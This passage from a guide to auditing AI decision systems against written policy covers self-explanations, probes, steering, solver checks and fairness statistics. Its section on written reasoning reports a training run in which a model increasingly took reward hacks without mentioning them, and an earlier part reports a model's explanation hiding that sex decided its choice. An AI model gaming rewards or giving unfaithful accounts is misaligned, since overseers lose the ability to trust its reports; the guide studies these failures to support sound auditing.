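gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

For example, if explanations raise the accuracy of the predictions from 70% to 79%, they gain 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The models' own explanations also helped more than those from other models, even stronger ones, that had reached the same decision. The explanations therefore pass the test of comparing a self-report with an outsider's guess.

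Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the similar case wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, and its explanation was that, with equal numbers, it would avoid taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. The explanation gave a neutral principle and left out sex, which decided the outcome and is the sort of fact an auditor looks for. Across the income cases, however, changes to sex, race or age did not make misleading explanations more likely, while changes to education made them about 1.4 times as likely.

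### Predicting a changed decision

Models can learn to predict their own output without specific training in self-prediction. For instance, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) trained a small model to begin its answers to certain prompts with particular words. When asked, the model could then predict its first word, although its training had never included that question. But an auditor needs predictions about facts and thresholds, which are harder to make.

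An earlier study with the same lead author, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured this directly. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, to judge whether people earned more than $50,000 from their age and education alone. There were only 1,920 possible cases, so they could query every one and map exactly where each model's decision changed. They then asked the models to alter a case so that the decision would flip.

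The alterations worked 97% of the time on average, but they were usually far larger than necessary. In a similar task on house prices, o3 often answered with the biggest house the data allowed. This reveals little about the threshold, just as knowing that a benefits model would pay a 90-year-old reveals little about its age cutoff. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would flip the decision, only 36% of the answers on the income task flipped it. Across all three tasks, the models found the true smallest change about 15% of the time. Unstable decisions don't explain the failures, because 91% of the failed changes for the model the researchers checked still failed under all 50 rewordings of the task.

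These models are old, and newer evidence from *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) suggests that larger models more often name changes that actually flip their decisions. In the same study, one style of prompt produced smaller edits that were closer to the evidence people pointed to but less likely to flip the decision. An auditor therefore can't judge such an answer by how sensible it looks.

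### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an auditor with access to it gets an account of each decision without asking. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusion about predictive value when they used this reasoning instead of the explanations. But a model can write reasoning to justify an answer it would have given anyway. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) measured the rate of such after-the-fact justification at 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking. Those rates apply to that study's tests, and a low rate doesn't show that the reasoning mentions every factor behind a decision.

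Training can also teach a model to leave things out. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google looked for "reward hacks", which are shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task as intended. The share of these shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

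Words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number that the reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure caused it to mention them less. The run that produced these figures was small and did not contribute to any released model, so they don't describe Gemini 4 Argon.

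A lender could create a similar problem by penalising a model whenever its reasoning mentions an applicant's postcode. The model might stop mentioning postcodes but still use them. An auditor should therefore ask the developer whether training ever rewarded or penalised the content of the reasoning. If it did, the absence of a forbidden factor from the reasoning is very weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

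### Turning a self-report into a test

A self-report is most useful when it names a factor that the auditor would not have thought to test. For example, if a model's explanation of a refusal mentions the claimant's district, the auditor has a new factor to test and has spent almost no effort finding it. Self-reports are much less useful for finding a threshold or confirming that a model complies with the policy.

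To use one, the auditor can proceed as follows:

1. Ask for the rule in the same setting in which the model decides cases, since removing the policy from its instructions could change its decisions. Ask several times in neutral wording, and note which parts of the answer change.
2. Write the answer as a formal rule and list every point where it departs from the written policy.
3. For each departure, build counterfactual pairs for the fact concerned, and run both versions in new conversations.
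4. Test the policy's other conditions anyway, whatever the model stated about them.

Suppose a model's stated rule is that it pays the hospital-visit benefit to men from the age of 60. The auditor submits claims from men aged 60 to 64 who meet every other condition. If the model grants them, these decisions, rather than the stated rule, show that the threshold has shifted. If the model refuses them and pays from 65, it applies the age condition correctly and only its stated rule is wrong. The auditor then has no divergence to report, although a man of 62 who asked the model about his entitlement would get the wrong answer.

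## Looking inside the model with probes and interventions

An auditor with access to a model's internals can examine the numbers it computes while reaching a decision, instead of asking the model about its rule. A probe checks whether those numbers contain a particular fact about the case, such as the claimant's sex. An intervention changes the numbers to see whether the decision changes too. Both can reveal a factor that nobody thought to test. But they can also make a compliant model appear to break the policy, because a model's internals usually contain many facts that don't affect its decisions.

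A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, which the next layer takes as input. Alpaca, a small language model from 2023, has 32 layers, each producing 4,096 activations per token. This list is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the numbers.

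### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose a language model decides claims for the hospital-visit benefit from letters, and an auditor wants to know whether it registers that a patient is an in-patient. The auditor would:

1. Run a few thousand claims through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually for the last token before the decision.
2. Fit a weight for each activation so that the formula below matches the known patient types.
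3. Score the result on new claims, and compare the score with the share of the more common patient type.
4. Repeat this at other layers.

The formula for a linear probe is

P(in-patient) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)),

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *w*·*h* is the sum of each activation times its weight, and *b* is a constant. The model itself doesn't change. The weights also define a direction, and moving the activations along it raises the probe's estimate.

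A probe's high score may reflect what the probe learned more than what the model learned. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same probes to predict these labels. Since the labels are random, a probe can only learn them by memorising each word's label. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

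| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the large network could have got most of its score by memorising words. An auditor who probes for the race suggested by an applicant's name can run the same check by giving each name a random label and training a second probe on them. If the second probe learns those labels just as well, the original probe may only be recognising individual names. The auditor can also test the original probe on names absent from its training data.

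Selectivity is only a rough guide. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on random labels and so looked unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that success on the control task need not come from the probe alone.

### Why a successful probe doesn't show use

Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that the information is present in the model. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe read the correct answer from a model's final layer in 73.9% of the trials where the model had answered wrongly, compared with about 2% for guessing. Similarly, a benefits model could encode the distance to the hospital, because the letter mentions it, and still pay claimants at any distance. A successful probe for distance or race therefore doesn't show that the model uses that information in its decisions.

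A model may also use information that a probe fails to find. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. Replacing some middle-layer activations changed the count, even though probes could recover little about the count from them.

We can delete the direction that the probe found and see whether the model's accuracy falls, but Jiang (2026) shows in *Refit the Probe* why this isn't enough. Suppose a model stores the patient type twice and the probe reads only one copy. Deleting that copy disables the probe, but the model can still use the other. After such deletions in small models that tracked simple properties of a sequence, Jiang trained new probes, which recovered the original accuracy.

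A better test deletes one direction after another until no linear probe beats chance, then compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from deleting the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, this reduced task accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while deleting random directions reduced it by less than 3%. One of those models had lost only 0.02% when Jiang deleted a single direction, so an auditor who stopped there would have wrongly concluded that the model didn't rely on the information. The longer procedure still removes only what a linear probe can detect, so it might miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

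In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of a probe's direction matter to the model's answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual questions deceptively, then ranked 16,384 features by how closely they aligned with a truth probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

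Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe had found something the model used, but many of the features most closely aligned with the probe had little effect on the answers.

### Swapping activations to test a rule

Deleting information can show that a model relies on it, but not what rule the model applies to it. An auditor can test whether the model applies a specific rule by copying part of its activations from one case into another.

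Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, did this with Alpaca on a price-tagging task. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and Alpaca had to answer yes if the amount was in the range and no otherwise. It was right 85% of the time. One hypothesis was that Alpaca computes two true-or-false variables:

- *L*: the amount is above the lower limit.
- *U*: the amount is below the upper limit.

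Under the hypothesised rule, Alpaca checks whether an amount is above the lower limit of a range (*L*) and below the upper limit (*U*), and answers yes if both are true. With a range of $1.30 to $8.55, the answer is yes for $3.50 because both are true, and no for $9.50 because *U* is false. The researchers copy the part of the activations that supposedly holds *U* from the $9.50 run into the $3.50 run. If the hypothesis is correct, Alpaca should now answer no for $3.50. Copying *L* instead should change nothing, because *L* is true in both runs. The score is the share of swaps after which Alpaca gives the answer the rule predicts.

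The hard part is finding *U* in the model, because it may be spread across thousands of activations. For each of four hypotheses, Wu and colleagues kept Alpaca's weights fixed and trained a rotation of the activation space, with 16.8 million adjustable numbers, to make the swaps produce the predicted answers as often as possible.

| Hypothesised rule | Best score |
|---|---|
| Check the lower limit as a separate step | 0.90 |
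| Check both limits as separate steps | 0.86 |
| Measure the distance from the middle of the range | 0.70 |
| Handle the range as a single unit | 0.72 |

The two-limit rule scored 0.83 with the trained rotation and 0.53 with a random one at the same position. The last two rules scored about 0.60 with a random rotation, so training the rotation helped them much less. The two-limit rule still scored 0.83 when Wu and colleagues put irrelevant text before the prompt or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". They also ran the search on a model with random weights. The best score was 0.69, barely above the 0.66 from always giving the most common answer, and it fell to zero in the robustness checks.

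All four rules give the same answer for every price, so an auditor would count them as the same effective rule. The swaps show how Alpaca reaches its answers, which would help an auditor most if it explained Alpaca's mistakes. But Wu and colleagues left out ranges narrower than $2.50 or wider than $7.50 because Alpaca made too many errors on them.

### When a match proves little

Later work showed that the search for a match can succeed too easily. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a search that may use any reversible transformation of the activations can match any network to any algorithm that solves the same task. They also got a perfect score on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this result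 to an older philosophical argument that statements about what a system computes are trivial.

This proof doesn't cover the method of Wu and colleagues, which allowed only rotations. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) found a similar problem with simple linear transformations. In its opening thought experiment, a language model that uses "is" and "are" correctly is given an extra neuron that registers whether the subject of the sentence is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model's output stays the same on every input. But a linear transformation can tie this neuron to the direction that controls the verb. Swaps then change "is" to "are" according to the subject's gender, which makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose the verb, though it never does.

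The researchers found such false matches in real models. In Llama 3.1 8B, they appeared to find the variable that carries the one in two-digit addition. But deleting the two dimensions involved lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed them. (Models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so this is strong evidence rather than proof.)

A lending model could produce the same illusion. Its activations probably encode the sex that an applicant's name suggests, and some direction in them controls approval. A search that combined the two could make a compliant model appear to reject applicants for being women.

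This doesn't refute the price-tagging result. The transformations in *Parasite Features* were slightly more flexible than rotations, and rotations alone worked much worse on the same tasks. Two of the four rules also scored low, which shows that the search in Alpaca couldn't match everything. However, Sutter and colleagues proved that rotations can also produce false matches, under stricter conditions, so a high score alone doesn't establish that a model follows a rule.

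### Steering and the mortgage study

Steering is a simpler intervention that needs no search. The auditor averages the activations for two groups of cases and subtracts one average from the other. The difference *v* is a direction, and the auditor adds a multiple of it to the activations of a new case:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*.

The number α sets the strength. If the decision changes, the direction can influence it, but a large enough push in any direction can change a model's output. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the rate of the story events under study by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at double that strength. The direction from a probe had much larger effects than the random one, and showing this required testing both.

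Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) applied steering to mortgage decisions in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. They are researchers at the Bank of England, but the paper is a preliminary draft that gives their own views. They wrote 1,500 pairs of invented applications. The two applications in each pair were identical except for the name, which was typical of Black Americans in one and White Americans in the other. Google's Gemma 3 12B approved 27.13% of the applications with Black-associated names and 27.27% of those with White-associated names.

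The two versions got different decisions in 22 pairs. Gemma approved only the version with the White-associated name in 12 of them, and only the one with the Black-associated name in the other 10. Gemma showed no sign of a consistent preference, but if names play no role in the lending policy, each of these pairs contains a wrong decision that doesn't show in the equal averages.

The average difference between the two groups' activations grew from almost nothing in the first layer to a length of about 1,200 in the second-to-last. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this as the model amplifying the racial signal. But activations can grow from layer to layer in general, and the difference was about 1% of their size at both layer 24 and layer 46, so between those layers, at least, it grew roughly in proportion to the activations.

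In the last layer the difference dropped to about 8. The researchers describe this drop as a final safeguard, but it may partly be a measurement effect. Jiang points out that for another family of models, standard software rescales the last layer's activations before returning them. If the same happened here, the drop would not show that Gemma had suppressed the signal.

Tripathy and Buckmann then steered individual decisions. Gemma had approved 32 of 100 applicants with White-associated names. When the researchers pushed the activations for these applicants towards the average for Black-associated names in layers 18 to 24, nearly all the approvals became refusals at the highest strength. Pushing the activations for refused applicants with Black-associated names the other way produced few approvals. In Qwen2.5 14B, the asymmetry was reversed, and decisions about applicants with Black-associated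 names were the easiest to change. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering disrupted the output so badly that the model often no longer favoured either of the two permitted answers.

Finally, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to search for the racial signal at four layers of Gemma. The features that differed most between the groups had no recognisable connection with race. The signal may be spread over many features, or the dictionary of about 16,000 features may have been too small. The failed search is therefore weak evidence that the signal is absent, especially since Tiwari and colleagues cite evaluations in which sparse autoencoders did not consistently improve on ordinary probes.

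### Is an unused association a divergence?

A divergence is a difference in decisions, so an internal association that never changes a decision isn't one. The inert neuron in *Parasite Features* is an extreme example. The original model and its copy decide every possible case alike, so an auditor would have no basis in their decisions for passing the original and failing the copy. Tripathy and Buckmann acknowledge that information about demographic groups may have legitimate uses in other tasks.

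The argument for concern is that nobody has tested every case. The mortgage study used 30 names and a short, uniform application form. A real file might also mention a school, a church or a neighbourhood, and several such clues together might push the activations further than a name does. Tripathy and Buckmann argue that equal approval rates can't prove a model is safe while it still contains a signal that could reverse its decisions, and that the asymmetry can't be seen in the outputs.

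Evidence from steering deserves more weight if the steered states are ones the model could reach on real applications. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample, using a tiny network that assigns inputs to class A when its score is above zero. Two natural inputs from class B score 0. Adding the average difference between the classes' activations raises their scores to 0.5 and 0.25, so both flip to class A. But the score of 0.5 comes entirely from a unit that is inactive for every natural input. After a correction that moves the steered activations back among those of natural class A inputs, the decision no longer flips. The uncorrected experiment would therefore have revealed a pathway that the network never uses on natural inputs.

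The strengths used in the mortgage study make this a serious objection. The vector *v* is defined as the average change that switching the name produces, so a real switch corresponds to α = 1, but nearly complete reversal took α = 40. At layer 24, *v* is about 1% of the size of the activations, so a push at α = 40 is about 40% of their size.

Tripathy and Buckmann also took the difference from layer 46 and added it at layer 24, where it reversed every approval at α = 10. They conclude that the late signal is relevant to the decision. But the difference is much longer at layer 46 and their formula doesn't rescale it, so a lower α doesn't mean a smaller intervention.

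Their main answer to the objection is a placebo test. They repeated the steering with differences between names from the same racial group, and these reversed far fewer approvals, so it's unlikely that just any difference between names would have the same effect. But the placebo differences were also much shorter, and they don't mention lengthening them to match. At the same α, the placebo therefore moved the activations less, as well as in another direction. Random directions of the same length as the racial difference would be a better control. Even a perfect placebo would show only that the direction matters, not that real applications ever move the activations that far.

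Researchers can reduce the problem by keeping interventions closer to natural activations. When Grant and colleagues penalized unnatural activations during the search in the price-tagging experiment, the activations became more natural and the score didn't drop. They warn that hidden pathways may still become active. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) replaces the straight-line push with a path that follows the model's natural activations.

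The mortgage results therefore justify testing more cases, but they don't establish a divergence beyond the 22 pairs. An auditor could measure how far real applications spread along the racial direction, then build counterfactual pairs that combine a name with other clues to shift the activations equally far. If the model's decisions change, they diverge from the policy; otherwise, the internal association belongs in the audit report as a risk. Whether fair-lending rules cover information that a model represents internally but doesn't use in its decisions is a separate legal question.

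### What access the methods need

Probing requires access to the model's activations, and intervening also requires the ability to change them while the model is running. Searching for a match, as Wu and colleagues did, requires calculating how small changes to the activations affect the output. A sparse autoencoder has to be trained on the model being audited, which is a large project if the developer hasn't published one. Customers of commercial models usually receive only text and sometimes probabilities, so an auditor needs either the weights or the developer's cooperation. Alpaca, Gemma, Qwen and Llama have downloadable weights.

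Even researchers with full access to a model can easily measure one quantity and change another by mistake. In the Mamba family, the software returns a layer's new output separately from the running total of earlier layers' outputs. Jiang found that mistakenly using the earlier total gives activations that differ from the correct ones by 31% in the middle of the model and over 90% at either end.

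Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that regulators could require AI vendors to run steering tests. The vendor would then choose the layers, strengths and placebos, and those choices can determine the result, so the auditor should set them in advance. Testing a similar open model would not be a safe substitute, because Gemma and Qwen each approved the two groups at nearly equal rates but responded to steering in opposite ways.

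## Deciding whether a difference is a breach

Any of these methods can leave an auditor with a suspicious difference, such as a tree that pays the hospital-visit benefit to men from 60. To report a breach, the auditor has to show that the model's own decisions differ from the policy and that the policy leaves no room for the difference. The steps are:

1. Write the policy as code that returns "required", "forbidden" or "discretionary" for any case.
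2. Run the model and the code on the same cases. Count the required cases that the model refuses and the forbidden cases that it grants.
3. Use an extracted rule or a solver to find out where the disagreements lie.
4. Rerun every suspected disagreement on the model.
5. Work out the cause of each confirmed disagreement.
6. Estimate how many real people it affects, and how badly.

The count in step 2 comes from the model itself, so errors in a surrogate can't distort it. A surrogate is still useful afterwards for finding what the wrongly granted claims have in common. For example, a tree fitted to the model may show that all 40 come from men aged 60 to 64.

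Running two rules on the same inputs is a much better test of whether they agree than comparing their text. Graus ran the generated permit models and the official ones on every possible combination of inputs. Of the generated models that closely resembled the official model in structure, 36% agreed with it on fewer than half of the inputs. Of all the generated models that agreed with the official model on at least half of the inputs, 39% had a quite different structure.

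### What a surrogate can show on its own

Sometimes the auditor has only the surrogate, for instance because the developer has withdrawn access to the model. Suppose the surrogate differs from the model on a share *e* of cases, so that its fidelity is 1 − *e*, and from the policy on a share *d*. For a yes-or-no decision, the model and the policy differ exactly when the surrogate differs from one of them but not from both. If *b* is the share of cases in which it differs from both, then

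share on which model and policy differ = *d* + *e* − 2*b*.

The auditor doesn't know *b*, which can be anything from zero to the smaller of *d* and *e*. The share of cases where the model differs from the policy is therefore between |*d* − *e*| and *d* + *e*.

| Fidelity | *e* | *d* | Model differs from policy on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 15% | 5% | 10–20% of cases |
| 92% | 8% | 5% | 3–13% |
| 95% | 5% | 5% | 0–10% |

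The fidelity in the middle row is realistic, since *Data Synthesis for Testing Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2021) reports an average of about 92% for trees grown with TREPAN. At 95% fidelity, the auditor can't show any breach, because the model may follow the policy perfectly. The same was true of the four-condition tree that raised a false alarm about a compliant model. That tree differed from both the model and the policy on 1% of claims, so the model could have differed from the policy on 0 to 2% of claims, and the true figure was zero.

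The worst surrogate in the table gives the firmest evidence that the model departs from the policy. It matches the policy on 95% of cases but the model on only 85%. So on at least 10% of all cases, the model departs from the policy while the surrogate follows it, and an auditor can't find these departures by reading the surrogate. The 5% of cases in which the surrogate breaks the policy might all be false alarms, so the auditor would know that the model departs from the policy but not how.

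The bounds hold only if *d* and *e* come from the same mix of cases. They also don't account for sampling error. If the auditor measured the 85% on 200 cases, that figure has a margin of error of about five points either way.

### How many cases to test

Suppose the auditor can query the model, runs *n* random cases and finds no disagreement. If the model and the policy really differ on a share *p* of cases, the chance of this result is

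(1 − *p*)^*n*.

Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Under this "rule of three", an auditor who finds no disagreements in *n* cases can be 95% confident that the true share is below 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean cases, it is below 0.3%. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. As *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns, finding no events doesn't show that a drug never causes them.

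A divergence that affects one case in 1,000 escapes a test of 1,000 random cases with probability 0.999^1000, or 37%. A 95% chance of catching it takes about 3,000 cases:

| Divergence affects | Cases for a 95% chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|
| 1 case in 100 | 299 |
| 1 case in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 case in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Running 30,000 cases is cheap if both the policy and the model are programs, but very expensive if lawyers have to work out each reference decision.

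Testing a group where errors are suspected takes far fewer cases than testing at random. Suppose the model makes the wrong decision for a tenth of widowed claimants, who are 1% of all claimants. That is only one error in 1,000 claims overall, but testing 29 claims from widowed people would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The rule of three also applies within groups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for patients of a given age or sex. A test of 3,000 random claims would include only about 30 from widowed claimants, so even if it found no errors, the model could still be getting up to 10% of theirs wrong.

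### Searching with a solver

Random testing is hopeless for a divergence that affects one case in a billion. If both rules are available as formulas, a satisfiability solver can search for a disagreement directly. A solver is a program that takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. The auditor gives it the formula

*x* is a possible case, and surrogate(*x*) ≠ policy(*x*).

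Suppose the surrogate pays everyone from 60, while the policy pays women from 60 and men from 65. In outline, the solver works like this:

1. It treats each comparison, such as "age is at least 65", as a statement that can be true or false.
2. It tries a value for one statement and works out what follows. If the claimant is a woman, both rules reduce to "age is at least 60", so they can't differ. The solver abandons this branch.
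3. It tries the alternative. For a man, the rules differ if he is at least 60 but under 65, or at least 65 but under 60. The arithmetic part of the solver rejects the second combination and supplies an age for the first, such as 60.
4. It fills in the other facts so that the man meets the remaining conditions, and returns the complete claim.

To find more disagreements, the auditor excludes this claim and runs the solver again. That soon produces a long list of near-identical men. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair avoid this by reducing each result to the fewest facts that force the disagreement, then grouping the results by where the two rules differ. This left 148 representative cases across nine language models' versions of ten EU provisions. One of the nine models, Claude Opus 4.6, rewrote the cases as short stories for a legal expert to judge, but nobody separately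 checked that the stories matched the logic.

Comparing two decision trees is even easier. The auditor can pair each path in one tree with each path in the other and check whether any case could follow both. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) proves that this comparison stays manageable as the trees grow.

If the solver finds that the two formulas never disagree, that result is a proof. *Closing the Loop* (2026) points out that the widely used solver Z3 gives this guarantee for the kinds of arithmetic most rules need. But the guarantee covers only the formulas, so if one of them is a surrogate for the model, the model itself may still break the policy.

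### Why each hit needs a rerun

A surrogate may break the policy in a case where the model itself does not. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, checked for this when they tested whether models obeyed requirements such as "a higher income must never lead to a smaller loan". Their program fitted a decision tree to the model's decisions, and the Z3 solver searched the tree for a pair of applicants that broke the requirement. The program then ran both applicants through the real model. If the model treated them correctly, the program added the model's decisions to the tree's training data and fitted a better tree.

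In one example, a longer employment contract must not reduce the loan. The solver found two applicants, each with an income of $30,000 and no children. The tree gave a high loan to the applicant with a contract length of 9 and a medium loan to the one with a contract length of 10.

The solver-based method found violations in 68 of 90 models, compared with 58 for random testing that spreads its cases widely and 42 for a standard testing tool. All the violations were real, because each program had checked the ones it found on the model. Two of the 68 models came from a training method that is supposed to guarantee the requirement, and the other testers found no violations in either. However, the solver-based method missed nine models in which at least one of the others found a violation. All nine came from two data sets on which the models were inaccurate, and Sharma and Wehrheim think the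 trees imitated these models badly.

Whether a search finds anything depends heavily on the surrogate. Sharma, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *MLCheck*, extended the method to other requirements and allowed the surrogate to be a small neural network instead of a tree. In one experiment, they trained image classifiers to give a fixed answer whenever certain pixels had certain colours, then searched for images on which this failed. On the hardest versions, the search with a tree found no such image in any run, while the search with a neural network found one in every run.

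### Questioning the real program

Some models are simple enough for the solver to check directly, without a surrogate that could introduce errors. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) does this for models that predict ground movement in earthquakes by adding up the outputs of many decision trees. Each test in a tree compares one input value with a threshold, so the whole model translates exactly into a formula. The solver then either proves that a requirement holds for every possible input or returns a case where it fails.

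Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, go further and examine the whole program around the model. Their tool, soid, follows the possible routes through the code and records, as a formula, which inputs lead to which decision. An investigator can then ask whether the program would make a given decision in at least one of a family of cases (a "might" question) or in all of them (a "would" question). For a program that decides benefit claims, the investigator could ask "might it pay any man under 65?" or "would it pay every woman over 60 who meets the other conditions?"

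An example from Judson and colleagues shows why the code around a model matters. A decision tree rated people's health risk partly from body mass index, which is weight divided by height squared. The program expected kilograms and metres but received pounds and inches, so it calculated an index about 700 times too small and rated someone weighing 250 pounds as low risk. The tree was correct, so an audit of the tree alone would have found nothing. Judson and colleagues asked whether the program would rate this person as high risk at any weight, and soid found such a weight in about four seconds. They don't report the weight, but given the size of the error, it was probably absurd enough to lead an investigator to check the units.

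Most questions about the main example, a simulated car crash, took under 20 seconds to answer. Letting another car's position vary over a continuous range raised this to between two and five minutes. The tool required programs that always give the same output for the same input, and it didn't support deep neural networks, so auditors couldn't have used it on a language model. They still need surrogates or direct testing for such models.

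### Four explanations for a confirmed difference

Suppose the code for the hospital-visit benefit refuses a 62-year-old man, but the model grants him the benefit every time the auditor repeats the claim. Model error is one of four possible explanations, and the auditor should rule out the other three before concluding that it is the cause.

The first possibility is that the auditor encoded the policy wrongly. Perhaps a transitional provision lets men born before a certain date claim from 60, and the code leaves it out. A solver can't settle this, because it shows only that two rules conflict. *MANTRA* (2026), which builds compliance tests for AI agents, compares two encodings of the same policy and allows that either could be wrong. Vernie and Grabmair traced one of their conflicts to an encoding error. Under EU law, a contract term can be unfair only if the consumer did not individually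 negotiate it. To count a term as not negotiated, the encoding by the language model Kimi K2.5 required both that the business had drafted it in advance and that the business couldn't prove negotiation, although either is enough. It therefore cleared a gym whose manager had improvised a limit on liability at the sign-up meeting. Kimi's encoding also shared a second error with the one by GLM-5.1, which comparing the two could not have revealed.

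The auditor should therefore return to the source paragraph for every confirmed difference, preferably with someone who didn't write the code.

The case may also be discretionary, for instance because the policy lets an officer waive the age condition for hardship. Vernie and Grabmair found that a clause in the EU AI Act's ban on systems that infer people's race from biometric data can be read in two ways. Four of the language models' versions banned a system sold to police forces and four allowed it, depending on whether they limited the law enforcement exception to lawfully acquired data. Legal commentators also disagree about this clause.

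A third explanation is established practice. Officials may have paid men from age 60 for years, whatever the manual requires, and the model may have learned this from their decisions. The auditor can check by looking up how officials decided similar past claims. If a binding ruling or official guidance authorises the practice, that ruling or guidance belongs in the written policy, and adding it removes the difference. If nothing authorises the practice, both the model's and the officials' decisions are breaches, and retraining the model on the same records would reproduce the problem.

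If none of these applies, the model is wrong. The auditor should distinguish wrong decisions from wrong explanations. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a solver that checks the reasons given for benefit decisions against the statute and lists the provisions they conflict with. A conflict means the explanation is wrong, but the decision may still be right.

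### Testing many groups at once

A single confirmed case is enough to show that a consistent model breaks a clear rule. An auditor needs statistics when the model answers inconsistently, or when the question is whether its error rate in some group is too high. An auditor who tests 100 groups at the usual 5% level should expect about five false alarms even if the model treats every group correctly. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.4%.

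The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests and so keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) recommends it only for independent groups, but the guarantee also holds for overlapping ones, such as women and women over 60. However, the correction misses many real problems.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups that the auditor flags. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) sets out the steps for an audit of *m* groups:

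1. Calculate a p-value for each group, which is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the group has no problem. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most (*k*/*m*) × 5%.
3. Flag the first *k* groups.

Suppose an auditor tests ten groups and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.030 for five of them and above 0.2 for the rest. The limits for the first five are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so the procedure flags four groups. The auditor would flag five with no correction and only one with Bonferroni. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) shows that for large samples the procedure also works with overlapping groups when the outcome is yes or no, such as a grant or refusal.

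As another safeguard, auditors who can generate new cases can search one set for suspicious groups and then test only those groups on a fresh set.

A detectable difference may still be too small to justify withdrawing a system. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) therefore tests whether a difference exceeds a tolerance fixed in advance. Suppose an agency tolerates an error rate of up to 1% in any group. If the model gets 15 of 1,000 claims from one group wrong, the error rate is 1.5%, but the 95% lower confidence limit is only about 0.9%, so the auditor can't certify a violation. With 30 errors in 2,000 claims, the rate is the same, but the lower limit rises just above 1%, so the auditor can certify a violation.

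Tang and colleagues also offer more sensitive tests for early warnings. With the settings in their simulations, the most sensitive test would flag a group exactly at the tolerance 12.6% of the time in large samples, compared with 5% for the test meant for formal findings. That sensitivity suits an auditor deciding where to look next. The tolerance is a decision about the system as a whole, and a claimant whom the model wrongly refuses has still suffered a breach even if the error rate is 0.1%.

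### Weighting by caseload and harm

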